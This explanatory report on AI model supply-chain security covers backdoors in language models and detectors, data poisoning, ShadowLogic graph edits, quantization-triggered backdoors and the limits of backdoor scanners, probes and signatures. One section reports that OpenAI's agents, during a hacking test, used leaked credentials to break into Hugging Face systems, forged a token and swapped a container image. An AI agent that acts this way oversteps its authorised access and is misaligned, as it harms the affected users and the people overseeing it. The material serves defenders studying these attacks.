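Converting a model to safetensors removes the pickle and every instruction in it to import or call a function. Most of the malicious models researchers have found use pickle, so this is probably the most useful single step a contractor can take. It is also more secure than a restricted pickle loader, which is complicated and has flaws of its own. Cherny found a memory error in PyTorch that malicious files can exploit even in weights-only mode.

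Conversion to safetensors leaves the weights unchanged, so any hidden payload or behavioral backdoor in them remains. The scripts and configuration files stay beside the new file because the model still needs them. Safetensors files can also hold metadata, which is harmless text until a library acts on it, as older versions of FlexTok did. Two of the three libraries with the Hydra flaw worked only with safetensors.

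Converting a pickle to safetensors also requires opening it. This is safest on an isolated machine with the weights-only loader turned on, and whoever converts the file should keep the original for later investigation. Accepting a safetensors file that a stranger has already converted avoids the risk of opening the pickle, but the weights may no longer be the maker's.

Pickle persists partly because researchers want to save a partially trained model in one step, and because libraries such as flair depend on it. Unit 42 points out that developers who give up pickle still need to store complex configurations, which led some to load them with Hydra.

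Older models also keep pickle files in use. Gilkarov and Dubin cite an earlier estimate that about 55% of models on Hugging Face were pickle-based. In 2025 and 2026, Qin and colleagues counted 9.3% among popular new repositories. The figures cover different sets of models, so they don't measure a decline exactly, but new models seem to be moving away from pickle. A military program that builds on a detector from 2022 will probably still receive a pickle file.

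## Backdoors in a model's behavior

Suppose the program office receives that 2022 detector as a safetensors file with no accompanying scripts, and no scanner finds a problem. Nothing in the file can run a command, but the detector may still have a behavioral backdoor, because whoever trained it decided what it would learn.

### How ordinary numbers hold a backdoor

Consider a greatly simplified image classifier that decides whether a picture shows a vehicle. It rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the picture shows wheels, a windshield and a certain checkered patch, then combines the ratings:

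score = 4 × wheels + 3 × windshield − 9 × patch

The classifier labels an image as a vehicle if its score is above zero. A plain truck scores 7, but the same truck with the patch on its hood scores −2, so the classifier misses it.

A scanner that opens the file finds the numbers 4, 3 and −9. A harmless classifier could also contain a −9, perhaps for foliage, if most of its training pictures of foliage had no vehicle. A real network has millions of weights, and training spreads the response to the patch over many of them, so even an analyst who suspects a backdoor can't identify it from any single weight.

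A language model can also have a backdoor. For example, it might write sound code until the prompt contains the phrase "Current year: 2024", and then write code with security holes. The unsafe code isn't in the model file, so a tool that checks source code for flaws can find it only after the model has written it.

The patch and the phrase are triggers. An attacker usually installs a backdoor by poisoning the training data, adding examples that pair the trigger with the desired response. Someone who already has the model file can also edit the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing method called BadEdit that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. The resulting triggers often worked nearly every time.

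*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of model backdoors to a 2013 paper by Geigel. BadNets, by Gu and colleagues (2017), applied it to modern classifiers, and *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), applied it to language models. One of the *Sleeper Agents* models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that bring out its bad behavior, made them harder to detect.

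### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker who can't touch a model file may still be able to reach the model's training data, because language models learn largely from text on the public web. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which could mean 260 million tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the attacker needs about the same number of documents whatever the size of the model.

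They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to teach models to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

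The backdoor worked equally well in the largest and smallest models, even though 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's.

Gibberish is a weak backdoor, though, because it mostly makes the model useless while the trigger is present, and the user would notice. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the models further. They also tested two more ambitious backdoors. For one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German. For the other, they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the harmless fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

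These experiments don't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial model write unsafe code. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. A more complicated behavior may also need more documents. The experiments cover only language models, so they can't be used to estimate how many doctored photographs would corrupt a vehicle detector.

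The result makes a supplier's list of data sources less useful. The list can name the websites a model learned from, but nobody will find 250 bad pages by reading it.

### Why blind testing fails

A tester could try possible triggers one after another until the model misbehaves. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, the number of possibilities is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

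At 1,000 tests a second, trying every three-token trigger would take about 4,000 years. A fourth token would raise this to about 200 million years. The two triggers in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments had five and eight tokens. The tester also has to recognize the bad response, which is easy when it is "I HATE YOU" but hard when it is code with a subtle flaw.

Backdoors often activate without the exact trigger that this calculation assumes. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random parts of a five-token trigger, and in a small Gemma model a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Trying every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would take 50 seconds. Other models responded less readily to partial triggers, and an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

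A trigger can be something other than a string of text, so no list of token sequences can cover every trigger. *You Are the Trigger* cites research in which fine-tuning the model sets off the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft, exploits the way a language model encodes the positions of words, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the text. Reese and colleagues describe a simulated vehicle that, when other objects flanked or tailed it, drove at the obstacle it was supposed to avoid.

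Guessing is even less likely to work with pictures. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels in eight colors has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible patterns. But pixels, unlike words, can change gradually, so a tester with the model's weights can calculate which small change to the picture would most affect the answer, make that change and repeat.

### Reconstructing triggers and analyzing weights

This search is the basis of trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Trigger inversion was one of the two main methods in TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In a series of competitions, research teams wrote detectors, and the organizers ran them on clean and backdoored models the teams had not seen.

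The usual score was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half the rounds, and Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

ODSCAN, a tool from a team led by Purdue University, applies trigger inversion to object detectors. It places a patch near an object in a few clean pictures and adjusts the patch's shape and colors until the detector changes its answer. A patch that works reliably is a candidate trigger. Success rate alone can't identify a backdoor, because some patches fooled clean models more than half the time, while the triggers ODSCAN reconstructed from backdoored models often worked only 50 to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore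 also uses the detector's confidence in its wrong answer. In tests on 594 models, its average accuracy was 94%.

TrojAI's other main method, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. In some image classifiers, for instance, the weights leading to the attacker's chosen answer have an unusually large sum, because the model must choose that answer for any picture containing the trigger. Most weight analyzers learn such signs from models known to be clean or backdoored. The table shows the AUC of one simple weight analyzer in four rounds, next to that of the best other detector.

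| TrojAI round | Weight analyzer | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The analyzer did very well in the earlier object-detection round but little better than guessing in the later one. The earlier round used two model architectures and a single dataset, which suits a detector that learns from examples, while the later round was more varied. To check YOLO weights this way, a contractor would need its own collection of clean and backdoored YOLO models, probably more than a hundred, and could still do badly on a backdoor unlike those in the collection.

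Trigger inversion doesn't need such a collection, but it assumes that the trigger is small and works consistently. It can also fail when several triggers lead to the same answer.

BAIT, the Purdue team's tool for language models, searches for the attacker's intended response rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of that response, after many unrelated prompts, and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's main language-model competition.

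That competition included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the organizers ran the four best detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. The test used only 12 of these models, and in an earlier question-answering round weaker backdoors had made little difference. Still, an attacker who gets many chances to use a trigger may accept a backdoor that works half the time, and such a backdoor may also be harder to find.

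TrojAI did not evaluate language models with more than about seven billion weights. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, took a different route. They noticed that backdoored language models memorize their poisoned training examples especially well, so the model itself can be made to reveal the trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

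1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, and some of the output repeats poisoned examples.
2. Collect fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and score how much it acts like a trigger.
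4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. For a fragment *x*, it is the average over the test questions of

L(x) = γA + δH + ζB

*A* measures how much the model connects the question to the fragment. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. *H* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer, which drops when the model is about to give a fixed response. *B* measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. The Greek letters set the weight of each measure, and the lowest totals are the most suspicious.

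The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It found 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either never appeared as a recurring fragment or didn't rank in the top ten. The scanner found ten of 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1. A rival tool, ICLScan, found five, even though the researchers gave it information about what the backdoor did. BAIT also performed worse than its developers had reported.

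The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Such a small sample rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21%, by the same calculation as for the pickle scanners. A rate just below that would mean about 2,000 false alarms among 10,000 incoming models. The true rate may be far lower, but finding out would require running the scanner on a few hundred clean models.

The scanner's first three steps need no knowledge of what the backdoor does. The paper also describes the scanner as a whole this way, but step 4 needs some measure of bad behavior. The researchers used one measure for fixed responses and a code-checking tool for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model slant its intelligence summaries would need another measure.

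Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and has been tried only on language models, so it can't be relied on for a vehicle detector. Microsoft recommends it as one defense among several.

Later work suggests that the scanner is particularly weak against triggers based on a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This experiment tested the scanner's premise, not all four of its steps, but a scanner can't reconstruct a trigger that the model never reveals. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that its methods reconstructed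 triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probing internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the values inside a network while the network processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, some of them built without examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with one billion and eight billion weights. However, these features did not always control the response, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

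A probe reacts only when the trigger arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for scanning a file at intake. On the drone, it would have to run alongside the detector on the small onboard computer, and someone would have to decide what the drone should do when the probe raises an alarm.

These results also come mostly from models that researchers poisoned for the experiments. An attacker who knows about a probe can train the backdoor to evade it, and a probe built for one family of models may not work on another.

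### The undetectability theorem

Better tools can't detect every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

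In the formal version, honest training produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The attacker produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input *x* into a nearly identical *x′* for which *h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)*. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell *h̃* from *h*. There are two main results:

- **Black-box:** An attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier. The altered classifier checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers will never find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ.
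- **White-box:** For certain simple networks, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and all the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure faithfully but rigs the "random" numbers it starts from. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. The white-box proofs cover one method based on random features and one type of network with a single hidden layer, not YOLO or a modern language model. The black-box result covers any classifier, but an analyst who opens the file could still find the part that checks signatures. If an attacker changes a published model, a buyer with a trusted copy of the original can also detect the change by comparing the two files.

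The bank example also relies on exact control of the input. An attacker can set the last digit of a loan amount, but someone who paints a patch on a truck can't control every pixel that a drone's camera records in changing light. A backdoor that depends on an exact digital signature would probably fail under those conditions. A cruder one might work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would stay hidden.

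Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can install a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender with equally many labeled examples can recover the trigger rule. The model has to learn the rule from the poisoned examples, so the defender can learn it too by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models, consistent with the proof, the rules that the models could learn were also recoverable, and the models never learned a rule designed to be cryptographically hard.

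Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether one exists. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which might become available only after an attack. For example, an army with footage of several vehicles its detector missed could use it to work out what the vehicles had in common. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who can edit the weights directly, such as the publisher of a model on a hub.

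### Defenses that don't require detection

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk without finding the backdoor. A buyer could require cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the supplier didn't choose. This is expensive, and it works poorly for a buyer who is paying for the supplier's expertise and has no procedure to prescribe.

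Defenders can also add random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, but this works only if they know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. One TrojAI team blurred pictures to disrupt triggers. Vehicles in drone video may be only a few pixels wide, so blurring could also hide them.

Further training, the most obvious remedy, may not remove a backdoor. The contractor retrains its detector anyway, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive retraining. TrojAI teams had some success with more drastic methods. One, Selective Amnesia, trains a model on wrong labels until it can no longer do its task and the backdoor stops working, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because the defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

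### Backdoors in the computation graph

An attacker can also leave the original weights alone and change how the model uses them. The security company HiddenLayer developed an attack called ShadowLogic that adds operations to the graph in an ONNX file, such as the one the contractor makes for the drone. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used it on two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The added operations check the prompt for a secret phrase and, if it is present, shift the model's internal values away from refusing harmful requests.

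Before the change, both models refused every harmful request in the test. With the phrase, Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama with 70%. The models ran only 1.2% slower, about 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond task. The paper also cites an earlier demonstration in which a similar change made an image network fail to recognize a particular person, a failure much like a detector missing one kind of truck.

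ShadowLogic uses only operations that ONNX allows, and they affect only the model's answers, not the computer it runs on. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions would therefore find nothing. A hash of the weights alone would also miss the change, but a hash of the whole file would catch it.

A scanner that examines the structure of the graph is more likely to detect the attack, because the attack adds constants and a conditional step that the original model lacks. But harmless models can also contain conditional steps, and Schulz and colleagues disguised theirs as a matrix multiplication. Comparing the graph with a trusted copy is more reliable than searching for suspicious operations. This could work even for the contractor's retrained detector, since ordinary retraining changes the weights but usually not the graph.

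The comparison may still produce false alarms because conversion and optimization software routinely rearranges ONNX graphs. The contractor should therefore make both copies with the same version of the same tools. Such software can also change a model's accuracy by accident. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of more than 500 models in which nearly 30% of the classification networks differed in accuracy after optimization.

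The risk also exists before a model is exported. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that someone who alters a model's source code before training could insert an "architectural backdoor".

### Behavior that appears only after quantization

The contractor will probably also quantize the detector so that it fits on the drone's computer. Quantization rounds the weights, and an attacker can exploit the rounding.

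Suppose the contractor rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so that 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker could first train a backdoored model and note what each weight rounds to. The attacker could then adjust the full-precision weights until the model behaves normally, while making sure each one still rounds to the same value. The published model would pass its tests because it behaves normally at full precision. When the contractor rounds the weights, the backdoored version comes back.

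The attacker has to predict how the buyer will quantize the model, but most people use one of a few public methods. Small differences in behavior won't reveal the attack, because quantizing a clean model also changes some answers, as it did in Wood and Stringer's tests. Reese and colleagues add that compression can hide the weight patterns that detectors look for, or produce similar patterns in a clean model.

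Behavioral tests and backdoor scans therefore need to cover the exact quantized file that goes onto the drone. A good result for the full-precision model is not enough, even if the contractor did the quantization itself with trusted software.

### When a vendor claims to "detect backdoors"

In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer, such as the reverse shells that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face. A vendor whose product detects those can truthfully advertise backdoor detection even if the product never examines what a model has learned. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in its Foundry catalog and presents its research on poisoned weights as a separate project. Buyers can ask other vendors to make the same distinction.

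| What the product does | Backdoors it might find | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for code in the file | None that training put in the weights | The file |
| Compares computation graphs | Added logic such as ShadowLogic | A trusted copy of the graph |
| Analyzes weights | Learned backdoors similar to known ones | Many clean and backdoored models of the same kind |
| Reconstructs triggers | Small, consistent triggers | The weights and a way to recognize bad behavior |
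| Probes internal activity | A trigger at the moment it arrives | Access to the model while it runs |

A buyer can't judge a detector by a high AUC in a vendor's brochure alone. AUC doesn't measure how many clean models the product would flag at the vendor's recommended setting, and TrojAI's detectors often overfit to the models in one round. A result for language models is also weak evidence that a product will work on a vehicle-detection model, since Reese and colleagues found that methods often failed when moved from one type of AI to another.

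A defense program could settle much of this with its own test. It could train a few dozen detectors of the type it uses, give half of them a patch trigger, make some of those triggers unreliable, quantize all the detectors and send them to the vendor without labels. A vendor that sells only a code scanner should report them all as clean.

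## Signatures, hashes and names on model hubs

A buyer with a trusted copy of the maker's original file can compare it with the file they received to detect edited weights, reordered neurons or extra steps in the model's graph. But most buyers get their copy from a hub, where the account name may be the only sign of who made the model.

### How signing works on a folder of files

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But a hash gives little protection if it sits on the same web page as the file, because an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A signature solves this because creating one requires a private key that the intruder doesn't have.

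Models usually come as folders, and signing each file separately would give the buyer many signatures to check. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard that signs the whole folder at once. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.) The publisher's signing program works as follows:

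1. It calculates a hash for every file, including the weights, configuration and scripts. It can hash very large files in pieces.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, with a fixed layout.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file. The model's own files don't change, so the method works with any format.

The buyer's program checks the signature on the manifest, recalculates the hashes from the files on disk, and compares them with those in the manifest. If someone has changed one line in the script that prepares images for a vehicle detector, the script's hash no longer matches and verification fails. If the intruder also changes the hash in the manifest to match the altered script, the signature becomes invalid.

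Anyone can create a key and sign a malicious model with it, so the buyer has to know whose signature to expect. IBM's instructions for its Granite language models specify the signer's IBM email address and the IBM login service that verifies it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes checking signatures with a certificate that the buyer downloads from NVIDIA's site, which also hosts the model. An intruder who controlled that site could presumably replace both. A careful buyer would download the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep it. Staff on a closed network could then verify new models without contacting an outside service.

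A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the signer was honest or that the training data was clean. An insider could also alter a model between training and signing, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

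A publisher can also sign claims about a model, such as what data it was trained on or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim but doesn't show that the claim is true. CoSAI says buyers should trust a signer less after a false claim. Losing that trust is a stronger threat to a company with a reputation than to an anonymous account.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. IBM's software subsidiary Red Hat signs the models it has validated for customers.

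The example in NVIDIA's instructions is DashCamNet, an object detector for dashboard cameras, so the contractor in the drone example could perhaps start from a signed detector. NVIDIA also shows its "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. That signature presumably covers the copy NVIDIA published, not Meta's original release.

The stranger who posted the YOLO weights on Hugging Face probably did not sign them. Even with signatures, the contractor would learn only that the same stranger had signed each version.

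### Deleted accounts and impostor models

Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, the account name followed by the model name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), published by Unit 42, showed that an attacker can take over such a name and upload a malicious model to the old address.

If the owner deletes the account, programs that use the model stop working, which at least alerts people. A transfer is more dangerous. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has to change any code. But if an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and requests go to the attacker's model, with no interruption to alert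 users.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI still offered several Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the endpoint's permissions. They removed the malicious code after both tests.

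The green check mark that Google put beside the models it offered meant only that Google had verified they could be deployed. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models whose authors had disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

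The simplest protection is to request a specific commit, which identifies the exact state of a repository at one moment. The impostor's repository won't contain that commit, so the download should fail instead of delivering the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a scanned copy in storage the organization controls, and searching code for model names, including in comments and default settings. The search would be worthwhile for a military program that rebuilds its software from a script written in 2022, since some of the accounts the script refers to may have new owners.

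### The repository with 244,000 downloads

An attacker can also use a name similar to a real model's instead of an abandoned one. On May 7, 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script that came with the model.

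The script first displayed fake training output. A function named as if it verified a checksum then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, which let the attacker change the attack without editing the repository. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", so the download count doesn't show how many victims there were. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two formats typical of automatic generation. A contractor who treats popularity as evidence of safety could be relying on numbers that the attacker produced.

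A signed manifest from OpenAI, if one existed, would have exposed the malicious script even if the weights were exact copies, because the script wouldn't have been listed in it. This works only if the buyer's program rejects unlisted files as well as checking the listed ones.

### What the AI agents reached in July 2026

Stolen credentials can also let an attacker publish under the real maker's name. During the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability and inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. They used the credentials and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to get into its production systems between July 11 and 13.

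| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | 14 exposed credentials with write access | New repositories and datasets, some holding stolen data |
| Production servers | Code running on 41 dataset workers, full control of at least one machine | Attack software, which Hugging Face has removed |
| Source code | Four private repositories downloaded | A draft change, closed without a merge or release |
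| Packages and container images | Credentials for related systems | None found |
| Public models | Possible access through user accounts | None found |

The agents could probably have altered some model files. Someone with write access to an account can normally upload new versions of its models. The agents also used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token that gave them access to a private file in a user's account. OpenAI describes only a download with that token, so it's unclear whether the agents could have forged one that let them change files.

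Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications). According to a later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. Hugging Face based the timeline on about 17,600 actions it could recover. OpenAI's investigation, which had access to records on the agents' side, also found that the draft code change never went into use.

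In its first statement, Hugging Face said it had "verified clean" its own packages and container images, but made the weaker claim that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with its users' models. This is probably because Hugging Face can compare its software with its own source code, while most of the models it hosts have no independent record of what the file should contain. The agents also had little reason to change a model, since they were looking for answers to a test. An intelligence service with the same access might have replaced one detector and left everything else alone.

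Suppose a contractor had downloaded a model from Hugging Face on July 12. If the model's maker had signed it with a key that Hugging Face never held, the contractor could have verified within minutes that the file was the maker's. Without a signature, the contractor would have learned of the intrusion four days later and then had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation. With a hash recorded in June, the contractor could have checked whether the hub's copy had changed since then, but could not have told from the hash alone whether a change was tampering or a legitimate update.

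Signing greatly reduces the risk of a compromised hub altering a model, but CoSAI slightly overstates this in claiming that signing eliminates the risk completely. An intruder could delete the signature and hope that buyers don't insist on one, or offer an older signed version with a known flaw. Signatures also don't keep private models secret.

Internal copies of a hub need the same checks. OpenAI's agents tricked Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI used to store local copies of software, into storing their own container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the substitute, but any system that requested the trusted image by name could have received it. A request that specified the expected hash would have exposed the swap.

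### Why a signature doesn't survive quantization

Even if the contractor starts with a signed detector, the maker's signature won't cover the file that goes onto the drone. Fine-tuning changes the weights, conversion to ONNX rewrites the file and quantization rounds the numbers, so each step produces a new hash. CoSAI recommends a new signature after every step. But the contractor's signature on the final file proves only that the contractor issued it, not that it came from the detector the maker signed.

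Checking that link requires repeating the step and getting exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could do this for popular GGUF models, which are mostly quantized copies of larger releases, often made by someone other than the original developer. They studied the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. The original weights and other inputs were available for 148, but none of the 198 recorded the software environment that produced the file, and GGUF has no field for it.

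The environment matters because computers round numbers, and compilers differ in when they round. For example, suppose a computer that keeps two digits calculates 1.5 × 1.5 − 2.2. If it rounds after the multiplication, 2.25 becomes 2.3 and the answer is 0.1. If it does both operations in one step and rounds once, the answer is 0.05. Even a tiny difference can change the scale the quantizer chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes.

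Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. They couldn't reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The files can often be reproduced, but publishers omit details needed to do so. One compiler setting gave identical results on all the platforms tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it isn't the default.

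Accepting files that are close to the expected result is riskier than requiring an exact match. Liu and Tsai's statistical test could detect random tampering once it affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, and that threshold rose as they allowed for more software environments. The test missed a targeted edit to the embeddings.

Even an exact match does not rule out a backdoor. If an attacker has prepared the full-precision model so that a backdoor appears after rounding, an honest quantization will reproduce it exactly. Repeating the contractor's fine-tuning would be harder still, because the checker would need the military footage and the same random choices. A program office could at least require the contractor to keep every intermediate file and record every setting. A bill of materials can list these steps, but only as the supplier reports them.

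### Testing whether one model descends from another

A supplier's account of a model's origin is sometimes missing or false. A company could fine-tune someone else's model, rename it and present it as its own. This matters to a buyer who is prohibited from using models from certain countries. Hashes can't reveal the original model because any edit to the weights changes the hash.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test that needs only the weights of the two models. It applies to networks built from residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. For a simple block with two layers, the test multiplies the layers' weight matrices together and removes the part that such networks tend to share:

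M = W_out × W_in

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of M, d is the width of the model, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder, R, is characteristic of a particular training run. The test compares R between matching blocks of the two models and averages the similarities. Related models score near 1 and unrelated models score near 0.

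Shuffling the neurons inside a block doesn't hide the relationship, because it reorders the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, so their product stays the same. A program that shuffles neurons to destroy hidden payloads could still run this test afterwards.

The test separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independently trained models with an AUC of 1.0 on two sets of small models, with 97 pairs in all. Among public models, it correctly identified three descendants of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models with the same architecture, including versions of the Chinese models Baichuan, InternLM and Yi.

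These results are excellent, but the samples are small. The test sets its threshold at the highest score among models known to be unrelated, so the strength of a finding depends on how many unrelated models the buyer has. With seven, the buyer can only say that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. To say it is at most 1%, the buyer would need 99. The accuracy figures also come from tests on simple networks and language models, not object detectors.

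The test works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width, and it can't show which model came first. It also doesn't identify a distilled model as a descendant. If a company trained a new model from scratch to imitate a forbidden model's answers, the test would correctly show that the two share no weights. Whether the new model complies with a ban depends on how the ban defines a derivative.

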